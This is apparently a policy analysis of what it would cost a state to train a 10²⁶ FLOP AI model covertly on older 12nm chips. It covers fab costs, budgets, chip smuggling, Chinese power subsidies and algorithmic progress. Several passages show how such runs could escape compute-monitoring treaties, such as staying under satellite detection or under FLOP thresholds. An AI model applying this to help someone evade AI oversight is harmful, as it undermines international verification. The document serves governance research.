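CSET estimates that a 12nm fab with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month costs about $1.35 billion. It could make the wafers for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days. If CSET's estimate is too low by the same proportion at 12nm as Bajarin's estimate implies it is at 5nm, the fab would cost $2.1 billion. A state that built the fab only for this run would spend two to three and a half times as much on it as on the computers, unless the state had to pay for standard server equipment.

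A smaller fab would cost less, but not in proportion to its capacity. Scaling CSET's estimate down by capacity suggests that a fab able to make 6,300 wafers a year would cost $70 million, but it would still need at least one of every machine in the process, a clean room, and staff to run them. There are no public estimates for a fab that small, so its cost could be anywhere between $70 million and CSET's estimate for the larger fab.

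The time needed to build a fab might matter more than the money. CNAS estimates that building another advanced fab takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. An older process needs simpler machines, but a state building its first fab would also have to learn how to run it. A state that already has a commercial 12nm line avoids both the wait and the largest single expense.

### Comparing the bill with state budgets

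The next table compares the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP with some larger budgets. The new-fab column adds CSET's $1.35 billion. The figures for states and for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, are round numbers.

| Budget | Size | Share with an existing fab ($2.2 billion) | Share with a new fab ($3.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's annual economic output | $30 billion | 7% | 12% |
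| Manhattan Project in today's dollars | $35 billion | 6% | 10% |
| A middle power's annual military budget, such as Australia's | $40 billion | 6% | 9% |
| China's official annual military budget | $250 billion | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by five US companies | $700 billion | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The last figure comes from CNAS and covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, which planned to spend most of the money on AI infrastructure. At that rate they would spend $2.2 billion in a little over a day.

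China could pay without much difficulty, and it already has the fabs. A middle power could pay if it thought the result was worth several percent of a year's military spending. The cost would be severe for North Korea, although it has built nuclear weapons on the same small economy. North Korea would also have to pay for a new fab, and sanctions would make the equipment hard to buy at any price. A small nuclear-armed state is therefore more likely to lack a fab than the money for a training run.

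The cost of a training run grows almost in proportion to its size. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the site would draw 1,500 MW and the run would cost about $21 billion with an existing fab. That cost is more than half of the middle power's military budget and about 70% of North Korea's economic output, but only 9% of China's military budget. Cost therefore starts to rule out most states somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

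A large state that treated AI as a national emergency could buy far more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a US national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, around 830 times the 32,500 in the example, by spending an average of $230 billion a year on new hardware.

Governments haven't spent on anything like this scale so far. In the data Pilz and colleagues collected, companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The leading public machines got faster by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company machines. This record is a reason to doubt that many of the states that could afford a training run would choose to pay for one.

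A state with the money might also prefer to smuggle chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The example run needs 32,500 H100s, about 5% of the central estimate. They would cost $1.1 billion at the H100's release price, excluding servers, and need a site of only 44 MW. Smuggled chips are therefore competitive with homemade 12nm chips as long as the smugglers' markup is modest.

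### China's electricity discounts

Chinese local governments have already paid part of the extra cost of running less efficient chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Beijing banned certain NVIDIA chips in September 2025. Technology companies then complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, were more expensive to run. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 November that larger subsidies were cutting energy bills by up to half for some of the country's largest data centres.

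Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips* reports that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer the discounts only to data centres that run on domestic chips. Data centres that use chips from NVIDIA or another foreign supplier get nothing. The companies the discounts are meant to help include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. AIgazine adds that some provinces give cash grants, a few of them reportedly large enough to cover a year's operating costs, but that claim is less well supported.

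The discount roughly matches the efficiency gap. Wccftech repeats the *Financial Times* figure that Chinese chips are 30–50% less power-efficient than the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. At that efficiency, they use 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Halving the price of electricity would offset the extra use even at the high end of that range. It wouldn't quite offset CloudMatrix's 2.3- to 2.5-fold gap with NVIDIA's GB200, and it would offset even less of the gap for Huawei's 2026 systems.

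The discounts cost governments little compared with what the data centres cost to build. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would use about $108 million of electricity a year at 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The full discount would be a subsidy of $54 million a year, less than 1% of the site's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about older chips. Companies objected to the electricity bill, which is consistent with Khan and Mann's argument. But the state had created much of the problem by banning the better chips, and local governments then covered part of the cost so that the policy could continue. This is good evidence that a government will accept a higher cost per FLOP for a strategic aim. It is weaker evidence about a covert training run, because these are commercial data centres operating openly on chips mostly made with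 7nm-class processes, and the subsidies also build a domestic industry that China wants anyway.

### Experiments, users and faster rivals

One final training run uses a small part of a leading AI company's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world has around 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, and that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the supply at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. That share, two to three million H100-equivalents, could do the example run's arithmetic 250 to 370 times in a year.

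Matching that capacity would take 16 to 24 million V100-class chips. The computers alone would cost $37–56 billion at the central prices, and the sites would draw 9 to 14 gigawatts. No middle power could do this quietly, and it would be a major national project even for China.

A covert project has no customers, so it would need only the research part. Researchers would have to test methods at smaller scales before committing to the final run, and some of those tests would fail. Suppose the experiments took ten times as much computing as the final run. The 257,000-chip cluster could do them in two and a half years. Its hardware would already be paid for, and its electricity would cost about $106 million a year. Doing them in 90 days would take a cluster ten times as large, costing around $21 billion. A state could therefore save most of that money by taking longer, but with a greater risk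 of discovery.

The other objection is that rivals' computers keep getting faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware. Matching its peak speed would take 1.6 million V100-class chips. These would cost the state only $3.8 billion because it wouldn't pay NVIDIA's margin, but the site would need over 900 MW of power, three times as much as Colossus.

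If the trend continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. In 90 days at 40% utilisation it could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 600 times as many as the example run. Matching it at 12nm would take 160 million V100-class chips and 94 gigawatts of power.

However, rivals' faster chips don't raise the cost of a fixed amount of training, such as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 12nm. Rivals' progress also hasn't made computing cheaper to rent recently. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, because demand had grown faster than efficiency. An agreement that stopped other states from building larger machines would also break the trend.

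### How quickly the bill could fall

Better algorithms may be cutting training costs faster than the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, progress would offset the central 12nm penalty of 2.7 in less than 7 months, the 28nm penalty of 5.0 in about 11 months, and CSET's tenfold penalty in about 15 months.

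The next table shows the cost of enough V100-class computers to reach, in 90 days, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column uses the slower, threefold rate.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, at sixfold a year | V100-class chips | Cost of computers | Cost at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 257,000 | $610 million | $610 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 43,000 | $100 million | $200 million |
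| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7,100 | $17 million | $68 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1,200 | $3 million | $23 million |

After two years at the faster rate, the cluster would draw about 4 MW, little enough that satellites might not detect it. After three years, the run would fall below the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for a ban, though it would still need approval.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took much less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and said that since June Anthropic had favoured lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models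 from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

A state with $610 million of V100-class computers could therefore do the arithmetic behind most of 2026's Claude models in 90 days each. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. backslashN notes that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and also raises a problem for Plan A, a proposal to publish new algorithms on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Cheap, unmonitored 12nm clusters would weaken that assumption further.

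But the largest models may have taken more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods discovered since might have made training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, rebuilding that model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and building a better one would take more.

Compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability, which is one reason developers are looking for other measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A limit based on pretraining loss would apply equally to a model trained on 12nm chips, but monitors would need access to the model to check compliance.

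How far the cost falls also depends on whether the state learns the efficient methods. Companies keep many of them secret, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A covert team that knew only the published methods might need several times as much computing for the same result. If it needed three times as much, the computers in the example would cost $1.8 billion and the site would draw 450 MW.

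Small runs may benefit less than the sixfold rate implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little at small scales and more as training grows. In an invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP are large enough to gain from such methods, but the last rows of the table apply the full savings that developers found at larger scales to a much smaller run, so the threefold column is the safer guide for those rows.
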